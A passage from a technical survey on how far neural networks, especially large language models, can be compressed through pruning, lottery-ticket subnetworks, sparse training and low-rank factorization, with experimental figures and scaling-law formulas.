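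Frantar and colleagues would object that a pruned model given extra training should be compared with a dense model given the same extra training, and that the dense model would keep improving on large text collections. The objection is right if the question is whether pruning is a good use of computing time. It matters less for the compression gap, which concerns the network that training actually produced, regardless of how anyone found the smaller one. But it does mean that some of the gap could reflect unfinished training of the original.

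The bound thus depends heavily on how large an increase in loss we tolerate. With a tolerance of 0.02 nats, these results show a gap of at least 2 for LLaMA-2-7B. A tolerance of 0.32 nats raises the bound to 3.3, and 0.75 nats raises it to 10. Claims that a language model retains its performance at 90% sparsity usually depend on a large tolerance like this last one.

### What the averages hide

The average scores in the table cover seven multiple-choice tasks, on which guessing would score about 36. The model keeps roughly two thirds of its lead over guessing at 70% sparsity, a little over a quarter at 90% and less than a tenth at 99%. In one of the tasks, RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. LLaMA-2-7B gets 62.82% right, while its pruned versions score exactly 52.71% at both 90% and 95% sparsity. Many of the other badly damaged models have the same score to the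 second decimal, which suggests that they give one answer to every question. The average can therefore include a score of about 50 on a task the model can no longer do.

Averages can also hide damage at moderate sparsity. Mozaffari and colleagues report that when half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were deleted in one shot, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell only from 80% to about 76%. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, it fell from 63.6% to between 48% and 51%, depending on the method. Huang and colleagues report a larger drop for LLaMA-2-7B, where pruning with Wanda in the two-in-four pattern lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.3% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Pruning seems to damage knowledge of many separate facts before it damages common sense.

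Pruning harms multi-step reasoning even more. Jang and colleagues used BEST to prune Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. At 70% sparsity the model lost 0.26 nats, and its average on the seven multiple-choice tasks fell from 65.1 to 57.8, while its GSM8K score fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. At 90% sparsity it solved almost none of the problems. Accuracy on the factual questions in NQ-Open declined more gradually, from 25.9% to 14.4% at 70% sparsity and 5.6% at 90%. In one word problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five more. The model with 70% sparsity calculated the overtime rate correctly but added pay for only one overtime hour instead of five.

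A smaller drop in accuracy on each step could explain the large drop in mathematics. If a problem takes five steps and every one has to be right, a fall from 88% to 28% on whole problems corresponds to a fall from about 97% to 78% on single steps. The network was also retrained on general text, and Jang and colleagues suggest that training aimed at reasoning might restore some of the lost ability. Until someone demonstrates this, a pruned network that predicts text almost as well as before can't count as a smaller version of the same problem solver.

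A pruned network can match the original's score and still behave differently. *D^2Prune* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-70B at 50% sparsity had higher average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks than the dense original. Average accuracy measures how many answers are right, not which ones. A model that had 60 of 100 questions right could lose ten of those and gain ten others, and its score would still be 60. Average loss can also hide severe errors in rare cases. If pruning made the correct token ten times less likely in 1% of cases and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.02 nats. Huang and colleagues measured an increase of that size at 50% sparsity, which could come from slight damage everywhere or severe damage in a few places.

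### Pruned networks against small dense ones

When a pruned network performs worse than the original, the most important control is a comparison with an ordinary dense network that has the same number of weights as the pruned one. Suppose a network keeps a tenth of its weights after pruning and does somewhat worse than before. If a dense network with that many weights does just as well, the result confirms only that smaller networks do somewhat worse, not that pruning has found a remarkably small solution inside the large network.

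Jang and colleagues compared two pruned models with smaller dense models that had about as many weights. OPT-1.3B, pruned to 90.5% sparsity, reached a perplexity of 25.23, against 27.60 for the dense OPT-125M. Qwen2.5-1.5B, pruned to 67% sparsity, reached 12.03, against 12.87 for the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B. The pruned models had a lower loss by 0.09 and 0.07 nats. Jang and colleagues call the margin narrow, and the pruned models apparently also benefited from an extra round of training that the small dense models didn't get. The larger OPT model, pruned to about a tenth of its size, was therefore about as good as one would expect of a dense model of that size.

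Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, controlled the training data more carefully. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it using eight methods, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion more tokens. Some methods removed single weights and others removed whole layers or units. For comparison, they trained networks of the same shape and size as the pruned models from random starting weights, either on the 50 billion tokens alone or on all 250 billion.

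When both were trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned networks always had lower perplexity than the networks trained from scratch. Wanda's mask with no fixed pattern, for example, gave a perplexity of 8.37 after pruning and 10.66 from scratch, so the pruned network had kept something useful from the large one. This advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues deleted more, and disappeared at about 81%. Training from scratch on 250 billion tokens lowered the 10.66 to 8.57, a loss only 0.02 nats above the pruned network's. With this longer training, pruning gave the lower perplexity in four of the eight variants and training from scratch in the other four. Pruning stayed slightly ahead in the two variants that deleted single weights without a fixed pattern, but fell behind in the one that removed only whole layers, with a perplexity of 9.41 against 9.01 from scratch. For the variants that physically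 shrink the network, training from scratch also used almost 40% less computation, because it didn't require running the large model.

Given enough data, then, ordinary training of a half-size network can achieve most of what these pruned networks can do, without starting from a larger one. The experiment provides little evidence about how much smaller a network could be while matching the full-size model's performance, because the half-size networks, pruned or not, had higher loss than a full-size model would have had after the same training.

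Pruning results can be quite misleading without a comparison to smaller unpruned models. Larger models seem to tolerate pruning better, but this may not mean that they have more capacity to spare. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered its average score on multiple-choice tasks from 72.1 to 66.5, while removing half of Qwen3-4B lowered it from 65.4 to 47.6. But the halved large model still has about 16 billion weights, and it scores barely higher than the intact 4-billion model, which is a quarter of its size. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) similarly finds that, among models that represent text for search engines, pruned versions could compete with dense models of the same family only when no more than 10% to 20% of the weights had been removed.

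### Scaling laws for sparse networks

Comparisons between single pairs of models depend on which models happen to exist. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. With such a formula one can ask directly how large a dense network has to be to match a sparse one. Frantar and colleagues fitted one to 48 runs with language models and another to 112 runs with image models. They deleted the smallest weights gradually during training, starting a quarter of the way through and finishing at three quarters. Their formula has the form

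L = [a·(1 − S)^b + c]·N^(−β) + (d/D)^γ + e

where S is the sparsity, N the number of surviving weights and D the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The sparsity appears only in the square brackets. A sparse network with N weights therefore has the same loss as a dense one with m·N weights, trained on the same data, if

m = ([a + c] / [a·(1 − S)^b + c])^(1/β)

For language models, m is 1.59 at 50% sparsity, 2.16 at 75% and 2.63 at 87.5%. The values for image models are almost identical.

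These multipliers are bounds on the compression gap at equal loss, which the pruning experiments mostly did not provide. If a sparse network with N weights matches a dense one with 2.16·N, the dense network is at least 2.16 times as large as it has to be. An advantage of this bound is that both networks had the same amount of data. It also shows why pruning usually makes a network worse. A network at 75% sparsity started with 4·N weights and ends up as good as a dense one with 2.16·N, so it has lost nearly half of its effective size, even though it outperforms every dense network with N weights. Because it needed the 4·N weights during training, the bound applies to the size needed to represent a solution, not the size needed to learn one.

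The multiplier grows more and more slowly. As S approaches 1, the term with a vanishes and m levels off at ([a + c]/c)^(1/β), so under the formula even extreme sparsity brings only a limited benefit. The limit may reflect the pruning method as much as the networks. Frantar and colleagues tuned their procedure to work reliably at many sizes rather than to prune as well as possible, and they expect better methods to improve the constants. At a 64-fold reduction their networks sometimes got worse again, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and training. The runs were also small by current standards, with at most 85 million surviving weights for language, although the formula was close for a model with 2.3 billion weights pruned to 75% sparsity. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) extends the approach to networks that store weights with fewer bits, and expresses each kind of compression as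 an effective number of ordinary parameters.

In this formula the multiplier depends on the sparsity but not on N, so the gap that pruning can reveal would be about the same for small and large networks. The results for BEST fit this fairly well. At 90% sparsity the added loss is 0.64 nats for Qwen3-4B, 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, 0.68 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.72 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.75 for LLaMA-2-7B, with no clear trend over an eightfold range of sizes. One-shot pruning does get easier as models grow, but Frantar and colleagues suspect this is because large models are more robust to disturbances in general, not because a larger share of their weights is unnecessary.

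All of this assumes an unlimited supply of new text. When new text runs out, developers have to train on the same text several times, and dense networks then gain less and less from additional weights. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this case with 500 training runs in *When Data Is Scarce*. Their networks are sparse throughout training, but at intervals the smallest weights are deleted and the same number are added back in random places. With 1.3 billion tokens of distinct text, their fitted law predicts that the best dense network has 2.60 billion weights and that a sparse network with 0.68 billion reaches the same loss. The dense network would then be at least 3.8 times as large as necessary. For a hundred times as much text, the law gives 320 billion weights for the dense network and 71 billion for the sparse one, a factor of 4.5, but these networks are far larger than any they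 trained.

The factor of 3.8 probably exaggerates the advantage of sparsity itself. Loss hardly changes with the number of weights around the best dense size, so a considerably smaller dense network would do almost as well as the one with 2.60 billion weights. The lowest loss overall also comes at a moderate sparsity of 45% to 50%. Very sparse networks do worse when data is limited, whereas under the law of Frantar and colleagues, loss keeps falling as sparsity rises if the number of surviving weights stays the same.

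### What the mask costs

Counting only the surviving weights flatters a sparse network. Someone who wants to store or run it also has to know where those weights go, and that information takes up space. If n positions contain k surviving weights, the number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. By the same counting argument that gives a lower bound on network size, picking out one of these masks takes about n·h(S) bits, where

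h(S) = −S·log₂ S − (1 − S)·log₂(1 − S)

A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. Deleting 95% of the weights leaves 350 million, which take up 5.6 billion bits. Since h(0.95) is 0.286, the mask adds 2.0 billion bits, for a total of 7.6 billion. Pruning therefore shrinks the network by a factor of 14.7, even though only one in 20 weights remains. The same calculation for other sparsities, per original position, follows.

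| Sparsity | Bits for weights | Bits for mask | Reduction in weights | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.8 | 0.88 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.47 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.29 | 20 | 14.7 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 100 | 66 |

At 99% sparsity, the mask accounts for a third of the total, and storing the surviving weights at lower precision would increase its share. A mask with a simple pattern takes fewer bits. If exactly two of every four neighboring weights survive, each group of four has only six possible arrangements, so the mask needs 0.65 bits per position instead of 1.

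These figures assume the most compact way of storing the mask, but programs that have to run quickly use formats that take more space. On a graphics processor, Jang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B at 95% sparsity needed 6.2 times less memory than the dense model, and Lee and colleagues found that it needed 7.8 times less. Text generation was between three and four times as fast. The number of multiplications by a weight falls nearly in proportion to the number of weights, but finding the remaining weights takes time, and so do the parts of the computation that pruning doesn't affect.

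The mask contains part of what the network has learned, namely which weights to keep. Comparisons with dense networks usually leave it out, because they match only the number of nonzero weights. OPT-1.3B at 90.5% sparsity has as many nonzero weights as OPT-125M, but at 16 bits per weight it takes up about 30% more bits once the mask is included, which could account for much of its narrow lead. Including the mask also reduces the multipliers reported by Frantar and colleagues. At 75% sparsity, each remaining weight needs 3.2 bits of mask in addition to its own 16, which lowers the multiplier from 2.16 to 1.8. The multiplier falls from 1.59 to 1.4 at 50% sparsity and from 2.63 to 2.1 at 87.5%.

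## Small subnetworks that can be trained on their own

A pruned network inherits its weights from a larger trained one, so it shows that a network of its size can represent a solution, but not that one can learn it from scratch. When researchers gave pruned networks new random weights and trained them again, the results were usually worse. But Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a pruned network could learn the task on its own if they reset its remaining weights to the exact values they had before the original training.

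The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, is at least as accurate as the full network after at most as many training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights and m is a mask with ones for the weights that are kept and zeros for the rest, the ticket starts from m ⊙ θ₀, which is each starting weight multiplied by its entry in the mask.

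They found the mask with iterative magnitude pruning. They trained the full network, deleted the fifth of its weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, and trained again. Fifteen rounds leave 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, of the weights. Each reset erases the weights' trained values, so only the mask carries information from one round to the next.

### The original experiment

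The smallest test network was LeNet, which has 266,000 weights and recognizes handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. At first, the tickets learned faster as they got smaller, and one with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the original, and returned to the original level at 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights. LeNet was therefore at least 28 times as large as it needed to be for this accuracy.

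As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. Accuracy then fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets. The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which suggests that they did not start close to their final values.

The experiment also worked on three larger networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, that sort the small color photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Their tickets stayed above the original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights were left. Nothing suggests that these tickets are minimal. Deleting weights in one step instead of gradually gave LeNet tickets that kept the original accuracy only down to about 5% of the weights, so the size at which tickets stop working depends on the method used to find them.

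Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a subnetwork with good starting weights. On this view, a large network is easier to train because it contains more candidate subnetworks. Springer and Kenyon gave the same explanation for the success of wide Game of Life networks. If the conjecture were true, training would be a kind of search for small circuits. But the experiment shows only that a small subnetwork can learn the task when the other weights are removed. The full network may well solve the task in a way that uses most of its weights.

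### What went wrong in larger networks

The method failed on VGG-19, an image network of 20 million weights, at the usual learning rate, where tickets did no better than the same masks with new random weights. It worked only when the learning rate was lower or rose slowly at the start. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues then repeated the experiment on several standard networks, including two trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

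| Network | Training data | Full network | Mask with original starting weights | Mask with new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

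Of the five networks, only LeNet had a winning ticket. In the other four, the original starting weights hardly helped, and the small subnetworks fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short of the full networks.

The small networks trained to full accuracy when the surviving weights were reset to their values from early in training. The reset point had to be 0.8% of the way through training for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16, 3.5% for Inception-v3 and 5.5% for ResNet-50.

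Frankle and colleagues explain the difference with a test of how much chance affects the outcome. They made two copies of a network, trained them on the same examples in different random orders, and measured the error of mixtures of the two results:

W(α) = (1 − α)·W₁ + α·W₂, for α between 0 and 1

The two copies are in the same region of good solutions if the error stays flat as α goes from 0 to 1, and in separate regions if it rises in between. When the copies separated before any training, the error barely rose for LeNet but rose to the level of random guessing for the larger networks. When copies of the larger networks separated later, the error no longer rose, so early training had already determined which region the network would end up in. At the highest sparsities, pruned networks reached full accuracy only if the error between their copies stayed flat.

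The repair also weakens the claim, because the small network no longer learns from a random start. The full network has to train for a while first, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching". The mask still comes from training the full network to the end, usually many times over. Like ordinary pruning, these results therefore put an upper bound on the size of the smallest network that can represent the solution, but they don't show that gradient descent could have found that network without training the full one first.

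When fewer weights are removed, the choice of mask matters much less. A random 16.8% of VGG-16's weights was enough to match the full network, at least with a suitable reset point, while ResNet-20, which is about 50 times smaller, needed a random 80%. Since a random mask contains no information about the task, this result means that VGG-16 was about six times as large as necessary even for training, and that much of its compression gap comes from using a very big network on a fairly small problem.

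### What the mask contains

By the formula for the size of a mask, specifying which 3.6% of LeNet's weights to keep takes about 60,000 bits. All of that information comes from the earlier rounds of training, so a ticket is already a partly trained network, even though each of its weights is back at its random starting value. The probability of drawing that particular mask by chance is about 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, although an unknown number of other masks would work too.

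The starting weights seem to contribute less. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a ticket still trains well from different starting values as long as each weight keeps its original sign.

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the mask geometrically. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask confines the network to the slice of that space where all the deleted weights are zero. In the earlier example of the network w₁x + w₂x, where the correct output is 2x, the solutions form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Deleting w₂ leaves the slice w₂ = 0, which crosses this line at w₁ = 2, so training within the slice can still succeed.

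Paul and colleagues found in experiments with three sizes of ResNet that pruning to high sparsities preserved accuracy only when each round's solution lay in the same region as the previous one, meaning that error did not rise along the straight line between them. They conclude that the mask identifies a slice of weight space that still crosses a region of good solutions that training has already found, and that pruning fails when the slice misses this region.

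This also explains why the deletions have to be gradual. Setting weights to zero moves the network away from its solution, and if the loss rises steeply around that solution, a large deletion takes the network too far from the region of low loss. After a smaller deletion, retraining brings the network back and produces a new set of small weights to delete. Repeating these steps can remove 90% of ResNet-50's weights with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping the trained weights and repeating the whole learning rate schedule works about as well as resetting the weights, which suggests that lucky starting values are not what makes these larger networks compressible.

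A mask from one network usually fails on another with different random starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the arbitrary order of the units in a layer. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Unit 5 in one network may therefore match unit 9 in another, so a mask made for the first network keeps the wrong connections in the second. The researchers trained two full networks, paired units that responded similarly to the same images, and reordered the mask to fit. The second network then trained to higher accuracy than with the original mask, especially if it was wide. But neither the reordered masks nor ordinary tickets did well from a completely untrained start, and the pairing requires two trained full networks instead of one.

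Adnan and colleagues also disagree with Paul and colleagues about how the sparse solution relates to the full network's. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found that error rose when they mixed the weights of the least pruned networks with those of the most pruned ones that still matched the full network's accuracy. Adnan and colleagues attribute such rises largely to the mixing itself, which shrinks the variation in the units' outputs. After correcting for this, they found the full and sparse solutions in the same low-error region. If they are right, the ticket is probably a thinned-out version of what the large network had already learned rather than a different, simpler solution. The difference in size between the two would then be mostly idle capacity.

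The relative importance of the mask and the starting weights is still unsettled. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) concludes from very small networks that a ticket needs both, because the mask picks out places where the starting weights are already close to the features the network will learn. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight, and found that the relative importance of mask and starting weights varies from model to model.

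### Subnetworks that need no weight training

If a mask can hold so much information, choosing the right mask might be enough to make a network perform well without training its weights. Zhou and colleagues found masks that gave 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10 when applied to a network with untrained random weights, where guessing would give about 10%. This led to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, with its weights unchanged, performs as well as a trained network.

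Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved a version of it. Take any target network with ReLU units and suitably bounded weights. A random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose outputs are almost the same. The proof imitates the target's weights one at a time. Since

w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x)

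two paths through an extra layer can stand in for a single weight w, provided that the random weights along them multiply to roughly the right values. Among enough random units, some will happen to fit, and the mask deletes the rest. The subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but the random network around it has to be enormous. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, write out the number of units in each extra layer as

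n²·⌈(64·ℓ²·n³/ε²)·ln(2n²ℓ/δ)⌉

for a target with ℓ layers of at most n units, an error of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ. For two layers of 100 units, with ε and δ both 0.01, this comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ units.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to something practical by adding up several random weights to imitate each target weight. To find one random number within ε of a target, one needs about 1/ε draws. But ten random numbers already have 1,024 subsets, each with its own sum, so the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The width of the extra layers falls to

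C·n·ln(n²ℓ/min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. In the same example, this is about 1,450·C units instead of 4 × 10¹⁷. Orseau and colleagues independently reached a logarithmic number of units per weight by assembling each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like the digits of a number.

Pensia and colleagues tried their method on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights and an accuracy of 97.19%. They drew about 21 random numbers for each weight and had a solver choose the best subset. The resulting network had the same accuracy, but it used 3,725,871 random numbers, more than nine for every weight it replaced. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required the trained network's weights as its target.

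Strong tickets therefore provide little evidence about minimal size. The theorems start from a target network and show that a somewhat larger subnetwork approximates it. They also don't give an efficient way to find good subnetworks from data. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one.

In a pruned random network, the weights contain no information about the task, so the mask has to supply all of it, at no more than one bit per random weight. Storing 397,000 weights between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 2.6 million bits, while a mask with one bit for each of 21 random candidates per weight takes about 8.3 million. Pensia and colleagues use a counting argument of this kind to prove that the logarithmic factor is nearly the best possible for shallow networks. A network with no trained weights can therefore contain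 as much learned information as an ordinary one, and a size measure that ignores the mask leaves all of that information out.

### Sparse training without a large network

To find out what size is enough for learning, one has to train a sparse network without first training a dense one. The simplest way is to choose a random mask and keep it fixed. Dynamic sparse training, the method of Wu and colleagues, instead repeatedly moves some of the active weights to new positions. The number of active weights never rises, but the whole run can cover many more connections than are active at any one time.

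Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, traced the problems with dynamic sparse training in language models to the optimizer. Adam scales each weight's steps by a running record of its past gradients. A newly activated weight has no record, so its first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, while established weights usually move by less than the learning rate. The loss jumped after every change of mask. Their method, SMET, gives each new weight its own step count and raises its learning rate gradually over ten steps. It also uses a higher learning rate for sparser networks. The table gives the perplexity of a language model with 350 million weights after training on 2.6 billion tokens. SET is an older form of dynamic sparse training.

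| Active weights | Fixed mask | SET | SMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 24.71 | 21.61 |
| 30% | 23.55 | 26.38 | 22.93 |
| 20% | 25.40 | 27.87 | 23.93 |
| 10% | 27.44 | 28.96 | 25.85 |

The older method of searching for a mask during training did worse than keeping the mask fixed, so testing only that method would have suggested that searching is useless. With the repair, searching lowers the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats compared with a fixed mask. Going from 50% to 10% active weights raises the loss by 0.18 nats, so a better mask offsets only part of that increase.

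Larger models lose less performance. With a billion weights and 13.1 billion tokens, SMET reached a perplexity of 15.61, against 15.56 for the dense model, a difference of 0.003 nats. No language model result so far is closer to equal performance, but the share of active weights in this comparison is unspecified, so it gives no definite ratio. The percentages in the table also overstate the reduction, because the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back stay dense. With a typical vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these layers hold about 65 million of the smaller model's weights, so "10% active" means that roughly a quarter of all its weights are active.

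The factor of 3.8 from the fitted law of Wu and colleagues is also evidence about what sparse networks can learn, not only what they can represent, because their sparse networks don't start from a dense one. But some of the advantage comes from repeating the same text, and would disappear with unlimited fresh text. In their fit, 16 passes through a text are equivalent to one pass through about 5.3 times as much fresh text for a dense network, and 7.1 times as much for a network at 50% sparsity.

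The evidence from language models is thinner for tickets in the original sense. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that resetting weights to their values from early in training has produced such tickets in transformers. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model already trained on text contains many subnetworks suitable for further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A random subset of the weights is enough if it is large enough. But the rest of the model remains in use, so the finding shows only how few weights have to change and puts no limit on how small the model could be.

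## Low-rank factorization and lower precision

Some compression methods keep every connection but use less memory to store the weights, either by replacing a large matrix with the product of two thin ones or by using fewer bits for each weight.

### Splitting a matrix into components

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and any matrix is a sum of simple components. Each component measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a strength, and adds that much of one output direction. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds components whose input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their output directions, and lists them from strongest to weakest. The strengths are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. Keeping only the r strongest components gives the best approximation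 of rank r, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the weights.

For an m×n matrix, each component takes m + n numbers, so r components take r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights and each of its components takes 8,192 numbers, so factorization saves nothing until r is below 2,048. Shrinking the matrix to 80% of its size leaves 1,638 components and drops 60% of them. (Many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, so a tighter format could get by with r(m + n − r) numbers, but compression studies usually count r(m + n).)

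Low-rank factorization therefore works well only if the singular values fall quickly, and in language models they mostly don't. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of three language models with those of random matrices. The query matrices, which help determine what each token attends to, had some singular values far above the random range, but the matrices that produce the attention layers' output stayed close to random. Capturing 90% of the total squared strength of a large square random matrix takes about 51% of its components, so the factorized version is slightly larger than the original. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports a similar figure, 44% to 50% of full rank, for the changes that training made to the matrices of a small network. Squared strength is also a poor guide to performance. Cutting the matrices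 to 50 components preserved about 88% of it, but the networks performed no better than chance and began to recover only at 80 to 100 components.

### Why plain truncation does badly

In *AA-SVD*, Sinha and Fleuret (2026) applied plain truncation to LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B. At 80% of the original size, perplexity rose from 5.68 to about 20,000. When they chose which components to keep by their effect on typical inputs, perplexity rose only to 7.89.

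To see why, suppose a matrix with two components multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1, and the first input is typically about 0.1 and the second about 1. Plain truncation keeps the first component because its multiplier is larger, and drops the second, which causes a mean squared error of about 1 in the output. Dropping the first component instead causes an error of about (2 × 0.1)² = 0.04.

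To take this into account, a method such as SVD-LLM runs some sample text through the network and records the inputs X that reach each matrix W. It then looks for the low-rank matrix W′ that minimizes the error in the output, ‖WX − W′X‖², instead of the error in the weights, ‖W − W′‖². The exact solution is

W′ = SVDᵣ(W·L)·L⁻¹, where L·Lᵀ = X·Xᵀ

Here SVDᵣ keeps only the r strongest components. The matrix L scales each input direction by the typical size of inputs along it, so the truncation keeps the components that contribute most to the layer's output on typical inputs. L⁻¹ then undoes the scaling.

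*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) shows that weight error can be a misleading measure of how well a compressed model performs. Khilar compressed the attention output matrices of Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, with a method that reproduced the weights 37% more accurately than SVD-LLM. The resulting model had a perplexity of 159, against 50 with SVD-LLM at the same size. The error in the layers' outputs was also three times as large, so output error ranked the two methods in the same order as perplexity, while weight error ranked them in the opposite order.

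Xu (2026) notes in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* that approximating a weight matrix with k components loses at least a fraction 1 − k/ρ of the sum of its squared singular values. Here ρ, the stable rank, is that sum divided by the square of the largest singular value. If the singular values are 2, 1, 1 and 1, ρ is 7/4, and an approximation with one component loses at least 3/7 of the sum. This bound applies to error in the weights and does not set a minimum network size, because a network can tolerate a large error in its weights if its inputs rarely point in the affected directions.

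Sinha and Fleuret go further and adjust all the factorized matrices in a block together so that the block's output stays close to the original. This lowers the perplexity from 7.89 to 6.89. With plain truncation, it lowers the perplexity from about 20,000 to 7.35. The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B.

| Size of factorized matrices | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Added loss (nats) | Perplexity on C4 | Added loss (nats) | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
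|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.68 | 0 | 7.34 | 0 | 55% |
| 80% | 6.89 | 0.19 | 12.04 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 60% | 8.35 | 0.39 | 18.97 | 0.95 | 44% |
| 40% | 13.67 | 0.88 | 46.14 | 1.84 | 37% |

The sample text came from the training portion of WikiText-2, which probably explains why the damage looks so much smaller on that dataset than on C4, a collection of web pages. Remapping, a denser way of storing the factors, reduces the added loss at 80% of the original size to 0.06 nats on WikiText-2 and 0.13 on C4. Even so, this 1.25-fold reduction is small compared with what pruning can achieve. Removing a fifth of Llama-3-8B by factorization raises its loss on WikiText-2 by 0.43 nats, while deleting half the weights of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B in one shot with Wanda raised its loss by about 0.50.

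As with pruning, the results depend on the compression method. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) adds a correction to SVD-LLM that lowers the perplexity of a heavily compressed OPT-6.7B from 945 to 46. *SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns how much to stretch each matrix's rows and columns instead of calculating it from the inputs. The stretched matrices have a lower effective rank (a smoothed count of the components in use), and this reduction correlates strongly with the compression loss.

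Changing how models are trained makes a bigger difference. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls all weights slightly toward zero at each step, which multiplies every singular value by the same factor. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) instead subtract the same small amount from each singular value, so strong components hardly change while weak ones shrink toward zero. Allowing a 4% increase in loss (for example, from 3 nats to 3.12), they could compress models with 500 million parameters by a factor of 1.14 after ordinary weight decay and 1.89 after their method. In a model with half as many parameters, their method cut the effective rank by a factor of 2.17 while raising the loss by 1.1%.

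Ordinary training therefore misses solutions that have much lower rank and almost equal quality. These solutions are also hard to reach once training is finished. When Andriianov and colleagues briefly trained a finished model further with their method, the loss rose much more for the same reduction in rank.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning changes

Researchers often call neural networks "low-rank" without saying whether they mean the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) or the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The weights of language models are close to full rank.

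A network's activations can need far fewer components than its weights. An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score, calculated from the tokens' activations and a learned matrix. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compared the scores with the matrix in five language models, using 256-token passages from five old books. To capture 90% of the variance, the matrix needed 38 to 75 components out of a possible 64 or 128, while the scores on a given passage needed only 2 to 11.

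This doesn't mean that 11 components are enough for the network, because different texts use different ones. If a matrix handles 100 subjects and each uses ten directions of its own, the matrix needs 1,000 directions, even though a text on any one subject uses only ten. Methods that weigh errors by typical activations can therefore save only on directions that hardly any text uses. Capturing 90% of the variance also isn't the same as keeping performance equal. When Lee kept ten components of the scores, roughly 15% to 23% of a typical head's attention moved to different tokens.

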